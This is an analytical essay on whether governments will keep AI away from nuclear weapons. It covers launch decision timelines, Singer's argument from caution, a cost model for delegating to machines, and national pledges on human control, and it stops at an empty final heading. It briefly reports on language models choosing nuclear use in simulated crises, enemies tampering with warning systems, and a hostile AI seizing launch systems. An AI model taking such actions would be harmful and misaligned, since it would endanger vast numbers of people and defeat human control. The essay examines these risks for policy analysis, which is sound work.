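# Will AI be kept away from nuclear weapons? The argument from caution and the history of automated weapons

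## How a nuclear launch is decided, and where a machine could enter

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, computers, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons, and each has some version of the system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) estimates that the American one alone comprises about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Computers already do much of the work, and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made people worry that a machine might one day cause a nuclear war. Some people answer that governments will keep AI away from nuclear weapons because they are careful with their most dangerous weapons. Whether this argument from caution holds depends a good deal on what "away" means, because a launch comes at the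 end of a chain of separate tasks, and a state could hand some of them to a machine while keeping the others for people.

Most of what outsiders know about how a nuclear launch is decided concerns the United States, which has released more doctrine, testimony and declassified papers than any other nuclear power (Wellerstein, *NC3 Decision Making*, 2019). Wellerstein adds that in practically every nuclear-armed state, a single leader appears to have the authority to order nuclear use. The American process is therefore a fair model for the others in outline, though probably not in its details.

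### From detection to launch

States could use machines for five tasks in this process: reporting an attack, judging whether the report is true, recommending a response, releasing weapons when preset conditions hold, and steering a weapon after launch.

A country that wants to fire back before incoming warheads land has to detect the attack, assess it, confer, decide and launch while the missiles are in flight. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from Russian territory would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a missile from a submarine near the coast might need only half that.

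*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch authority, describes how the first warning would come from satellites. Their infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send the result to command centres in Colorado, in Nebraska and at the Pentagon. Machines already do this reporting, because people could not watch the whole Earth for missile plumes.

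Warning crews then decide how much confidence the report deserves. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, describes three checks at this stage. Human analysts interpret the data and ask, among other things, whether an attack makes sense given the international situation. Under a rule the military calls dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radars, must both detect the event, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Officials also confer to compare their sources. Waiting for the second sensor takes time. Radar would detect an ICBM roughly ten minutes after launch, a third of the way through its flight, according to Knight-Boyle. A president under pressure might order a launch without waiting for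 radar confirmation.

A machine's help looks most attractive in judging whether an attack is real. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that present American warning systems are semi-automated and leave interpretation to human operators, but that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot a sensor that has begun to malfunction. Both uses would improve the warning systems if they worked.

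Some designs for the same job could weaken the checks, however. Richter and Tom report in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026) that Chinese researchers have put much effort into software that merges readings from several sensors into a single assessment. Merging reduces the effect of any one sensor's errors and speeds up detection. But it can leave operators unable to tell which sensor detected what, which they need to know to apply a two-sensor rule. From this research and the Chinese military's emphasis on speed, Richter and Tom infer that China probably lacks a firm two-sensor rule. Their evidence is mostly technical papers, and they acknowledge that China's procedures are secret.

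If the alarm is not dismissed as false, officers bring the president into an emergency conference over secure lines. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, would probably brief the president on the available strikes. Planners prepare these options long in advance, and a military aide carries them in a "black book" wherever the president goes. A decision-support system, which is software that sorts evidence, identifies targets or recommends actions to a human decision-maker, could be used at this stage to rank the options or propose new ones. The president would keep the formal authority to decide. The software's influence would depend partly on who else was on the line, and Knight-Boyle points out that any of the senior advisers might be out of reach in a real emergency.

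The president then has less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose one, according to analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis puts the time at two or three minutes at best. Both estimates apply when the president wants to launch American ICBMs before Russian ones destroy them, though the president can always wait until the warheads land before acting.

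A state could take this step away from its leader altogether by fixing in advance the conditions under which it would launch its weapons. This doesn't require a machine. Knight-Boyle recounts that from 1957 to 1968, American officers had standing orders to carry out a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the country. If a computer replaced the officers, it would be releasing weapons under preset conditions, the most drastic of the five kinds of work.

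To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a card to prove their identity. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. For ICBMs, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch the missiles by turning their keys together, even if the other three refuse. The crews check that the order is genuine, but their procedure doesn't include judging the alarm behind it. ICBMs can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives, while American submarines need about 15 minutes to be ready.

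Sending the order and firing the ICBMs takes at least three minutes, so if an incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the president has to decide no later than about minute 27. Waiting for radar takes the first ten minutes, and assembling the conference, briefing the president and leaving any margin for error take more. If a submarine-launched missile arrives in 15 minutes, every step before the order has to fit into 12 minutes.

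Steering is the only machine task that begins after the decision to use the weapon. Nobody can recall or disarm an American ballistic missile after launch. Its onboard computer steers it towards a target that people chose beforehand, as computers have done since the early ICBMs. Newer hypersonic glide vehicles can manoeuvre after they separate from their rockets, so a machine has more steering to do and the other side's warning crews have more difficulty predicting where the weapon will land.

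### Fixed rules, machine learning and language-model agents

"A machine" can mean different things here. In fixed-rule automation, programmers write the rules, such as one that raises an alarm if a sensor reading stays above a threshold for a set time. An engineer can, in principle, trace the path from input to output to find out why the alarm went off. Such a system fails when something harmless satisfies its rules, as sunlight reflected from clouds did in the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

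Machine learning replaces written rules with statistical ones. During training, the system adjusts a vast number of internal values, called parameters, until they capture the patterns in a set of examples. It then applies those patterns to new data. This often works where nobody could have written adequate rules. But according to the article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a person who inspects the parameters generally cannot work out why the system reached a conclusion, and can recognise a bad conclusion only by testing it against a known truth. Such testing is difficult for nuclear warning because no country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to train and test the system on missile tests, space launches and simulations instead.

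Language-model agents are a more recent form of machine learning. A language model learns from very large amounts of text, and an agent built around one can take a goal stated in ordinary words, break it into steps and use other software to carry them out. In a nuclear command, such an agent would most naturally support the conference by reading intelligence reports and drafting options, though in principle it could do other work too. How any particular state uses AI in nuclear command and control today is not public, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.

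The automated warning and weapon systems of the Cold War all ran on fixed rules. Their history is good evidence of how much control states have been willing to give a machine, and under what pressures. It is weaker evidence of how a learned system would fail, because such a system can go wrong in ways that don't come from any rule a programmer wrote.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers sort automated weapons by the role a person plays in their use. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot act until a person selects or approves the action. The US Department of Defense adopted a similar definition in 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). A Minuteman ICBM, for example, stays in its silo until officers turn their keys. A weapon with a human on the loop acts by itself unless a supervisor stops it. A Patriot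 air-defence battery in its automatic mode will fire at what its computer classes as a threat while an operator watches, ready to intervene. A weapon with the human out of the loop has no supervisor, as with a naval mine that explodes when a passing ship sets off its sensor, whoever owns the ship.

These labels describe the moment at which a weapon acts and cover little of what happens before it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of a chain with no people in it that turns raw satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader. There is still a human in the loop because the leader has to approve, but the leader knows about the attack only from the machine's report. A state could thus automate the reporting, judging and recommending and still accurately describe its arsenal as under human control.

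### Why some states need speed more than others

The tight schedule applies only to a state that means to launch on warning, which is to fire its own missiles after detecting an attack but before the warheads land. American officials often call this launch under attack. The practice arose because missiles in silos cannot move and their positions are known, so a large enough first strike could destroy them on the ground. The danger is that a state acting on a false warning would start a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating.

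A decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a state's leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation, leaves even less time to decide. Chambers and colleagues call an attack on the national leadership the most worrisome threat in terms of decision time. A president who doubted that the command system would survive, or who expected to die, might feel pressed to order a launch early. Fear of such a strike also gives a state a reason to arrange for retaliation without its leaders, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, a partly automated system.

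Second-strike forces relieve much of this pressure because they can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate. The main example is missiles on submarines hidden at sea. A leader whose whole arsenal is in silos would lose it by waiting through a real attack, but would start a war by firing on a false alarm, so a machine that saves even a minute is very valuable. If half of the arsenal is on submarines that the attacker cannot find, a real attack is still a catastrophe, but the country can retaliate an hour or a day later, and the leader gains far less by deciding quickly.

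American policy draws on this reasoning. In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Department of Defense kept the ability to launch under attack but denied relying on it, and described US forces as "postured to withstand an initial attack." The wording may not last, since the Trump administration's own nuclear strategy review was forthcoming as of August 2026. The Arms Control Association discusses that review in *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

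Analysts disagree about whether to keep the fast option. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* argues that deterrence no longer requires a quick launch of land-based missiles, because most US nuclear weapons are on submarines at sea, beyond the reach of such an attack. Chambers and colleagues would keep the option. They argue that an attacker has less reason to strike if the missiles might leave their silos first, and they rate the chance of a massive American launch on a false alarm as extremely low. They agree that more survivable forces make a decision less urgent, but they add a condition often missing from the submarine argument, which is that the leadership and its communications must also survive, or nobody will be left to give the surviving submarines an order.

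Other states are in a different position. Wellerstein notes that the case for rapid decisions applies best to countries that might lose their weapons by waiting, or that are poorly equipped to detect or absorb an attack. He gives India and Pakistan as an example of a rivalry where that case is hard to dismiss. China long kept a small arsenal and is now moving towards a faster response. According to Richter and Tom, the US Department of Defense assessed in December 2025 that Chinese radars and infrared satellites can support a counterstrike before an enemy's first warheads detonate. The department also assessed that the satellites can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes.

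## The argument from caution, premise by premise

If the argument from caution is right, AI cannot cause a nuclear catastrophe. Peter W. Singer, a writer on war and technology whose books are on many American military reading lists, makes the fullest recent case for it in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). He argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, now or later. AI Frontiers published his commentary in June 2026, after newspapers had reported on simulated crises in which language models readily used nuclear weapons. Singer objects that such studies assume a leader who has handed the decision to an AI or who asks one for advice, and he calls either of these "the most unlikely of political outcomes."

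Sceptics of AI risk often rely on a more general form of the same idea. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, told TIME that fearing a superintelligent system will go wrong as soon as someone turns it on is like imagining that engineers in 1960 would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. TechSpot quotes him as saying that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it." The journalist Timothy B. Lee adds a motive in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He argues that a rogue AI would start out far weaker than governments and other powerful institutions, which "won't want to give up their power."

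The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains how such caution would work in practice. Organisations test a system in less critical work before they trust it with consequential decisions, and a system that took its instructions too literally would fail those tests. But Narayanan and Kapoor expressly leave military AI out of their essay and agree that it is a concern, so applying their reasoning to nuclear weapons goes further than they do. Singer's case is stronger than these general ones because his reasons are specific to nuclear weapons.

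### Singer's reasons

Singer begins with the technology. An AI that a government trusted with a launch would have to be more capable than people and adversarially robust, meaning that an enemy could not steer it by tampering with the data it receives. He grants that capabilities have come a long way, but robustness has proved very hard to achieve, and a nuclear power's rivals would have strong reasons to try to fool its systems. There is also no nuclear war to learn from.

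Paul Scharre, who led the working group that set the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, made the point about data in a public debate in January 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, he said that self-driving cars learn from abundant data and still sometimes hit parked fire engines. He was most worried about a warning system that worked well for years in peacetime, so that its users came to trust it, and then failed in a crisis unlike anything in its training.

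The lack of training data is a good reason not to let a learned system order a launch, but a weaker reason to expect that no machine ever will, because fixed-rule automation needs no training data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that the decisions of fixed-rule systems are also consistent. If a government wanted to launch its missiles whenever certain sensors gave certain readings, its engineers could program that rule directly. The lack of data also restrains a government only if it takes the problem seriously.

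Singer cites an American statute that favours keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. But he puts little weight on either, since governments can change laws or ignore them.

Most of his argument is political. He argues that leaders are confident in their own judgement, and that nobody expects a president to let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on nuclear war. He thinks Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would ever have considered letting an AI make that decision.

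That is convincing for a leader who is alive, informed and able to give orders. But a leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a war must choose between relying on a subordinate, relying on a machine and not retaliating. American presidents have already delegated the decision for this reason, in standing orders that officers held from 1957 to 1968. This shows that leaders will delegate the decision in advance if they fear nobody will be left to make it, though it doesn't prove they would delegate it to a computer, because the presidents delegated it to officers.

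Singer also expects public distrust of AI to end the political career of any democratic leader who proposed rebuilding the nuclear command system around it. He reports that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time." This assumes that the public would find out, but states keep such arrangements secret.

According to Singer, autocrats are even less inclined to share power. China's "Chairman Responsibility System" gives launch authority to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. But a ruler who dislikes sharing power with people may still be willing to rely on a machine. If he fears losing contact with his forces, he has to leave the decision to someone or something, and if he distrusts his generals, a machine that follows his instructions may seem safer. No public evidence shows an autocrat reasoning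 this way about AI.

Singer's last reason is that nuclear forces have little use for what AI does best. In the war between the United States and Iran in 2026, he writes, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and both sides used AI to find targets that moved and hid. In that sort of fighting, a military gains by repeatedly observing, deciding and striking faster than its enemy. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen long in advance.

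He is right about targeting, but the time pressure in a nuclear crisis comes from the need to check a warning before the warheads land. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued against Scharre in the 2025 debate, made this her main reason for using AI in nuclear warning, since every minute officers spend working out what is happening leaves the president a minute less to decide. Singer himself writes that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons can cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. So speed is useful to nuclear forces when they are checking a warning, which is also when a false alarm does the most damage.

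### The Chinese procurement requests

Singer offers one piece of data on what a nuclear power wants from AI. He writes that projects to use AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once" in a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military. A request for proposals is a public invitation to companies to bid for a contract. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the study he cites, comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and covers requests from 2023 and 2024.

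Singer inferred "not once" from the lack of any mention of nuclear projects in the report, not from a reported search that found none. The word "nuclear" does not appear in the report, which also gives no count of requests by military task.

The absence of requests for AI in nuclear command is also to be expected. The collection contains no classified documents, and the researchers identified no requests for major weapons systems. Many of the contracts were small, often with deadlines of three to six months, and the military aimed them especially at companies that had not worked with it before. A language model translated all the documents, and the researchers read a large subset of them by hand. China would be unlikely to advertise for nuclear command work here even if it were doing it, so the absence of such requests is almost as probable if the work exists as if it doesn't. The absence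 may still be slight evidence against such work, because Probasco and colleagues were surprised by how openly the military asked for help with other sensitive matters, including tracking satellites and attacking computer networks.

Probasco and colleagues found that the Chinese military had asked for decision-support systems that would gather news and social media, predict political tensions and help to set military objectives. They think the military wants such systems partly because it doesn't trust its own officers' decision-making. It also asked for software to pick out submarines from sonar data. None of these systems would give a machine authority over nuclear weapons. But the requests matter for the argument because software that predicts what a foreign government is about to do could shape Chinese leaders' decisions in a nuclear crisis, whether or not anyone bought it for that purpose.

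### Two claims under one name

The argument from caution contains two claims. The narrow claim is that no state will give an AI system the authority to order a nuclear launch. The broad claim is that states will keep AI far enough from nuclear forces that it cannot cause their use. Only the broad claim would justify concluding that AI cannot cause a nuclear catastrophe.

The narrow claim, that a computer should not decide on a nuclear launch, has wide support. Nobody in the 2025 debate wanted a computer to make that decision, even though the debate was about whether to bring AI into nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* likewise finds that "no serious proposal has emerged" to entrust the decision to a computer.

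Nearly all of Singer's reasons bear on this claim. The pride of leaders, the anger of voters and China's one-man authority all concern who gives the order. A president can keep that power while software decides, without voters knowing, which sensor readings count as an attack. The lack of data applies more widely, since Scharre cited it against using AI in warning as well as in launch decisions. But while it is a reason to keep AI out of warning, it is a poor guide to what will happen, because some of the people in charge want to go ahead. In the autumn before the debate, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said publicly that advanced AI would "improve our deterrence posture."

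It is easy to confuse keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons with keeping it from causing a nuclear war. Futurism's *AI Could Start A Nuclear War* says that AI will trigger a nuclear war only if people decide to build AI that can start one. The article covers a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND's own summary, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018), warns that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controls the weapons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, similarly writes that "one easy way" to avoid much of the danger is not to give computers the ability to launch. Yet its list of fears includes a computer that convinces people to launch by simulating an attack, which withholding launch authority would not prevent.

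Singer defends the narrow claim and rejects the broad one, as his title indicates. He thinks AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of new weapons. Anyone who cites him as proof that AI poses no nuclear danger is ignoring this half of his argument.

He goes beyond the narrow claim on one point, arguing that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. That may be true, but advice can also shape their judgement as they form it. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, accepts that machines will not make launch decisions but still expects AI to matter a great deal, because it will change how leaders think about escalation and risk.

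The narrow claim also covers only authority that a state chooses to give. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer lists what a hostile AI would need to exterminate humanity, including control over physical systems such as nuclear launch systems. He thinks this would be extremely hard to get, and that launching every warhead would probably still leave survivors. But he is describing an AI that takes control, and a government's refusal to hand it over is only one of the obstacles that AI would face.

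In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) makes a more careful case for something like the broad claim. He suggests that the risks of AI could themselves make decision-makers more careful about where they use algorithms and where they keep people, in early warning as well as in strikes. He presents this as one plausible outcome among several. He adds that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways. If that is right, caution will not lead every state to the same decision.

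### When a cautious state would delegate

In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre describes the "always/never dilemma" of nuclear command. A state wants its weapons always to work when its leaders authorise them and never to work when they don't. A careful government therefore fears both failures, and its choice between people and a machine depends on how often each would cause them.

A simple model makes this exact. Take a fixed period, such as a year, and let q be the chance that a real attack comes in that time. Let m be the chance of failing to respond if it does come, and f the chance, over the whole period, of responding to an attack that isn't real. M and F are the costs of those two failures. If people keep the decision, the expected cost of both failures together is q × m_human × M + f_human × F. With a machine it is the same sum using m_machine and f_machine. Delegation pays when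 the machine's total is lower, which is to say when

q × (m_human − m_machine) × M > (f_machine − f_human) × F

The left side is what the state gains from missing fewer real attacks, and the right side is what it loses through extra false responses. The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works, and nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose a warship has a 1 in 10 chance of coming under missile attack during a patrol. The crew would have so little time to react that it would fail to respond to half of such attacks, while an automatic system would fail in one out of ten. Each failure kills 200 sailors. The system also has a 1 in 100 chance per patrol of mistakenly shooting down an airliner with 300 people aboard, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the crew. On average, delegating to the system would save 0.1 × 0.4 × 200 = 8 sailors per patrol and kill 0.009 × 300 = 2.7 more people on airliners,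 so a cautious captain would switch it on.

A hypothetical state has missile submarines that an enemy cannot find. It estimates the chance of a large nuclear attack at 1 in 1,000 a year. Its people would probably manage to retaliate even after a terrible first strike, so they would fail only 5% of the time, compared with 1% for a machine. The chance of a false launch is 1 in 10,000 a year with people in charge and 1 in 1,000 a year with the machine. A false launch would start a war that kills 100 million people, and the state's leaders count a failure to retaliate as an equal loss. The table shows the result in expected deaths per year for this case and three variations.

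| Nuclear case | q | m, people / machine | f, people / machine | Gain from delegating | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure submarines | 0.001 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.0001 / 0.001 | 4,000 | 90,000 |
| Fear of decapitation | 0.001 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.0001 / 0.001 | 89,000 | 90,000 |
| The same fear in a crisis | 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.0001 / 0.001 | 890,000 | 90,000 |
| Secure submarines, machine errs less | 0.001 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.0001 / 0.00005 | 4,000 | −5,000 |

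In the first case, delegation does more than 20 times as much harm as good, so the argument from caution holds. Even that estimate is generous about the benefit of delegation, because retaliation does not bring back anyone who died in the attack, and many people would value it at far less than 100 million lives.

Retaliation is meant to deter an attack before it happens. The rule leaves this out because it treats q as fixed, whereas an enemy who knew that a machine was certain to strike back might be less willing to attack. But if the attack itself would also kill 100 million people, the machine would have to prevent about 85% of attacks to make up for its extra false launches. A state whose people can already retaliate 95% of the time has little reason to expect so large an effect.

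The answer changes if leaders fear decapitation. If they think an enemy's first strike would leave nobody able to give the order nine times out of ten, the expected benefit of delegating almost equals the expected harm. If a crisis then raises the chance of attack to 1 in 100, the benefit is nearly ten times the harm, even though the machine is no more reliable than before. A crisis might also increase the harm by making false responses more common, particularly from a machine exposed only to peacetime conditions. Horowitz's condition still follows from the arithmetic, since a state that is confident of its second strike has a low m_human and little to gain from delegating.

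Progress in AI could add to this fear. An article in Lawfare calls the American president's sole authority over nuclear launch a "single point of potential failure" and considers a future in which AI-enabled drones could assassinate the president. The country might then be less able to use its arsenal until it was clear who was in command. Washington could respond without turning to a machine, by authorising more people to order a launch. But a state that trusted neither its communications nor its officers would have fewer alternatives to automation.

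The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the argument from caution. If a machine makes fewer false launches than people do, the right side of the rule becomes negative, and the rule favors delegation as long as the machine is no worse at responding to real attacks. The enormous harm a false launch would do, which was the reason for keeping the machine out, is then the strongest reason for using it.

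The government's beliefs are what count here, and the lack of data matters again. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if an event hasn't happened in n years, we can be 95% confident only that its yearly chance is below about 3 in n. To show that a machine would launch falsely less than once in 10,000 years, engineers would need some 30,000 years of clean operation, or simulations good enough to stand in for them. The human record doesn't settle much either, since about 65 years of missile warning without a mistaken launch are compatible with a yearly risk of nearly 1 in 20.

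People therefore have to argue from cases. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* contends that in three past crises AI might have chosen war where people held back. In one of them, Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, realised why Soviet forces were readying real warheads and recommended that the United States not do the same. This is a good reason to think f_machine could be the higher number, but nobody can rerun the crisis with software in Perroots's place. If a government were convinced that its software was more reliable than its officers, neither it nor its critics could prove who was right.

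The rule also applies to the smaller jobs that come before a launch order, where the bar for delegation is much lower. Suppose the machine from the first row only judges whether an attack is real, and a leader still has to approve any response. If people catch 19 out of 20 of its false alarms, the chance of a false launch falls from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 20,000, half the rate for people working alone. A careful government could then refuse to let AI order a launch but, for the same reason, use it for early warning, which would make the narrow claim true and the broad claim false. If people caught only half of the false alarms, however, the chance would be 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the rate for people working alone.

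## What governments have promised, and what the promises bind

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons. Some promises cover only the decision to use the weapons, as the narrow claim does. Others also cover the warnings and advice that reach the person deciding, and so partly support the broad claim.

### What the wording covers

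The widest promise came from the United States, Britain and France, in a working paper they submitted in August 2022 to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They committed to keeping people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Executing a decision means sending the order and firing the weapons. Informing it ought to include detecting an attack, judging whether the warning is true and recommending a response. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons."

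The Arms Control Association has collected most of the main texts. The only statute among them is *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual act in which the U.S. Congress sets defence policy. The table's third column is an interpretation of the wording, because governments have mostly not explained it.

| Text | What people are to control | Does it reach warning and advice? | Who can change it |
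|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French working paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision | Yes | Each government, for itself |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same actions, for the president's decisions | Yes | The president |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Either government |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | The execution of the president's decisions | No | Congress |
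| Pakistani submission to the UN | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No | Pakistan's government |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Probably not | China's leadership |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Probably not | India's government |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes, but less specifically | The president |
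| Russian report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | People play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Russia's leadership |

Suppose a state lets software turn raw sensor data into a recommendation for its leader, and no one checks the recommendation first. The state would be keeping a promise worded like the Biden–Xi statement, because the leader still decides, but on a plain reading it would be breaking one worded like the 2022 working paper.

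Herbert Lin, a scholar of security and technology, is less sure that any current wording would rule this out. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* he argues that it would satisfy a promise of political control, and finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning data. His doubt applies well to Britain's June 2022 promise to maintain "human political control" of its weapons however it uses AI, but less well to the working paper, which explicitly mentions informing the decision. Even the working paper, though, sets no minimum for human involvement. An officer who glanced at the software's assessment for ten seconds and passed it on would arguably be involved in informing the decision.

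The American wording has also become slightly looser. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for all the critical actions that inform or execute a presidential decision. In its 2026 report the Trump administration dropped the reference to all critical actions and promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing" those decisions. The change may only be an abbreviation, and the Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming the earlier policy. But read literally, the new wording would allow a state to automate most of the warning process as long as one person took part somewhere.

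China's white paper gives people "the ultimate responsibility" and aims to prevent unauthorised actions. A commander can be responsible for a system that acts largely by itself, and a warning radar isn't a weapons system, so the text seems to leave China free to automate its warning network. Russia's phrase is even vaguer. It would permit a partly automated system such as Perimeter if people played the decisive part, and the Russian government would decide whether they did. Pakistan's statement covers only decisions on use, but Pakistan also endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, which repeats the working paper's language about informing and executing those decisions.

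The Arms Control Association lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, and it could hardly make such a pledge without doing so. North Korea acknowledges its arsenal, so it doesn't face this obstacle. Both governments voted against a 2025 United Nations resolution that demanded human control.

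Two governments could sign the same sentence about AI and nuclear weapons and promise different things, because they may define its terms differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found broad agreement on human control but no clear definition of the actions it covers. One government might take human control to mean that a person must approve an action, and another that a person can stop it. They add that Chinese writers use "nuclear command, control and communications" mainly for software and technical systems, while the American definition also includes planning and decision-making.

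Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", because they focus on what the person actually does. Russia has opposed putting that phrase into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it. The objection is convenient for a government that wants few restrictions, but it has some merit. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never been clearly defined either, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

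### Law, policy and declaration

Most of these texts are policies or declarations, which the government that made them can withdraw without anyone else's consent. The United States has shown how easily a government can change its position. In 2023 the State Department drafted an international declaration on responsible military AI that included the promise about informing and executing nuclear decisions. Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the published version omits the promise, but the United States endorsed it in Seoul a year later.

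Section 1638 is harder to undo, since only Congress can amend or repeal it, but it is a weak law. Its first half is a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion that creates no duties. Its second half declares it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decisions. The section contains no prohibition, penalty or reporting requirement, and it protects only what happens after the president has decided.

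Congress was more open to AI in early warning. It found that AI offers opportunities to strengthen the security of early-warning networks, but urged care that the software does not make nuclear forces easier to compromise. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision and lobbied for the law, goes further in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, describing the provision as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorisation. Encode therefore understood the law as securing the narrow claim and leaving the broad one open.

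Congress may pass a firmer law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, so this bill too covers only the decision to launch or detonate. Liang reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update its own directive. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but the Senate's had not advanced beyond the committee.

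### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they will put this into practice. Assembly resolutions are not binding, even when they use the word "demands".

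The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. According to the United Nations record, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear powers, Pakistan, India and China, abstained.

The vote is poor evidence that these governments want machines to launch weapons, so it counts less against the argument from caution than it first appears to. The resolution cites the Biden–Xi affirmation and the similar French and British policy, yet three of those four governments voted against it. They may have objected to its demand, which covers the whole command system and so goes further than what Biden and Xi had affirmed. They may also have objected to the request to publish their doctrines, which would give other countries a standard for judging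 their conduct.

The United States gave a similar explanation, although for a companion resolution on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the delegation's objection to "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, abstained on the nuclear resolution in committee, citing the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

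The resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. For that reason RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, calls it a key platform for further dialogue despite the nuclear states' opposition. But Kimball said in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers had held no sustained talks on how each would put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

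### Can anyone check?

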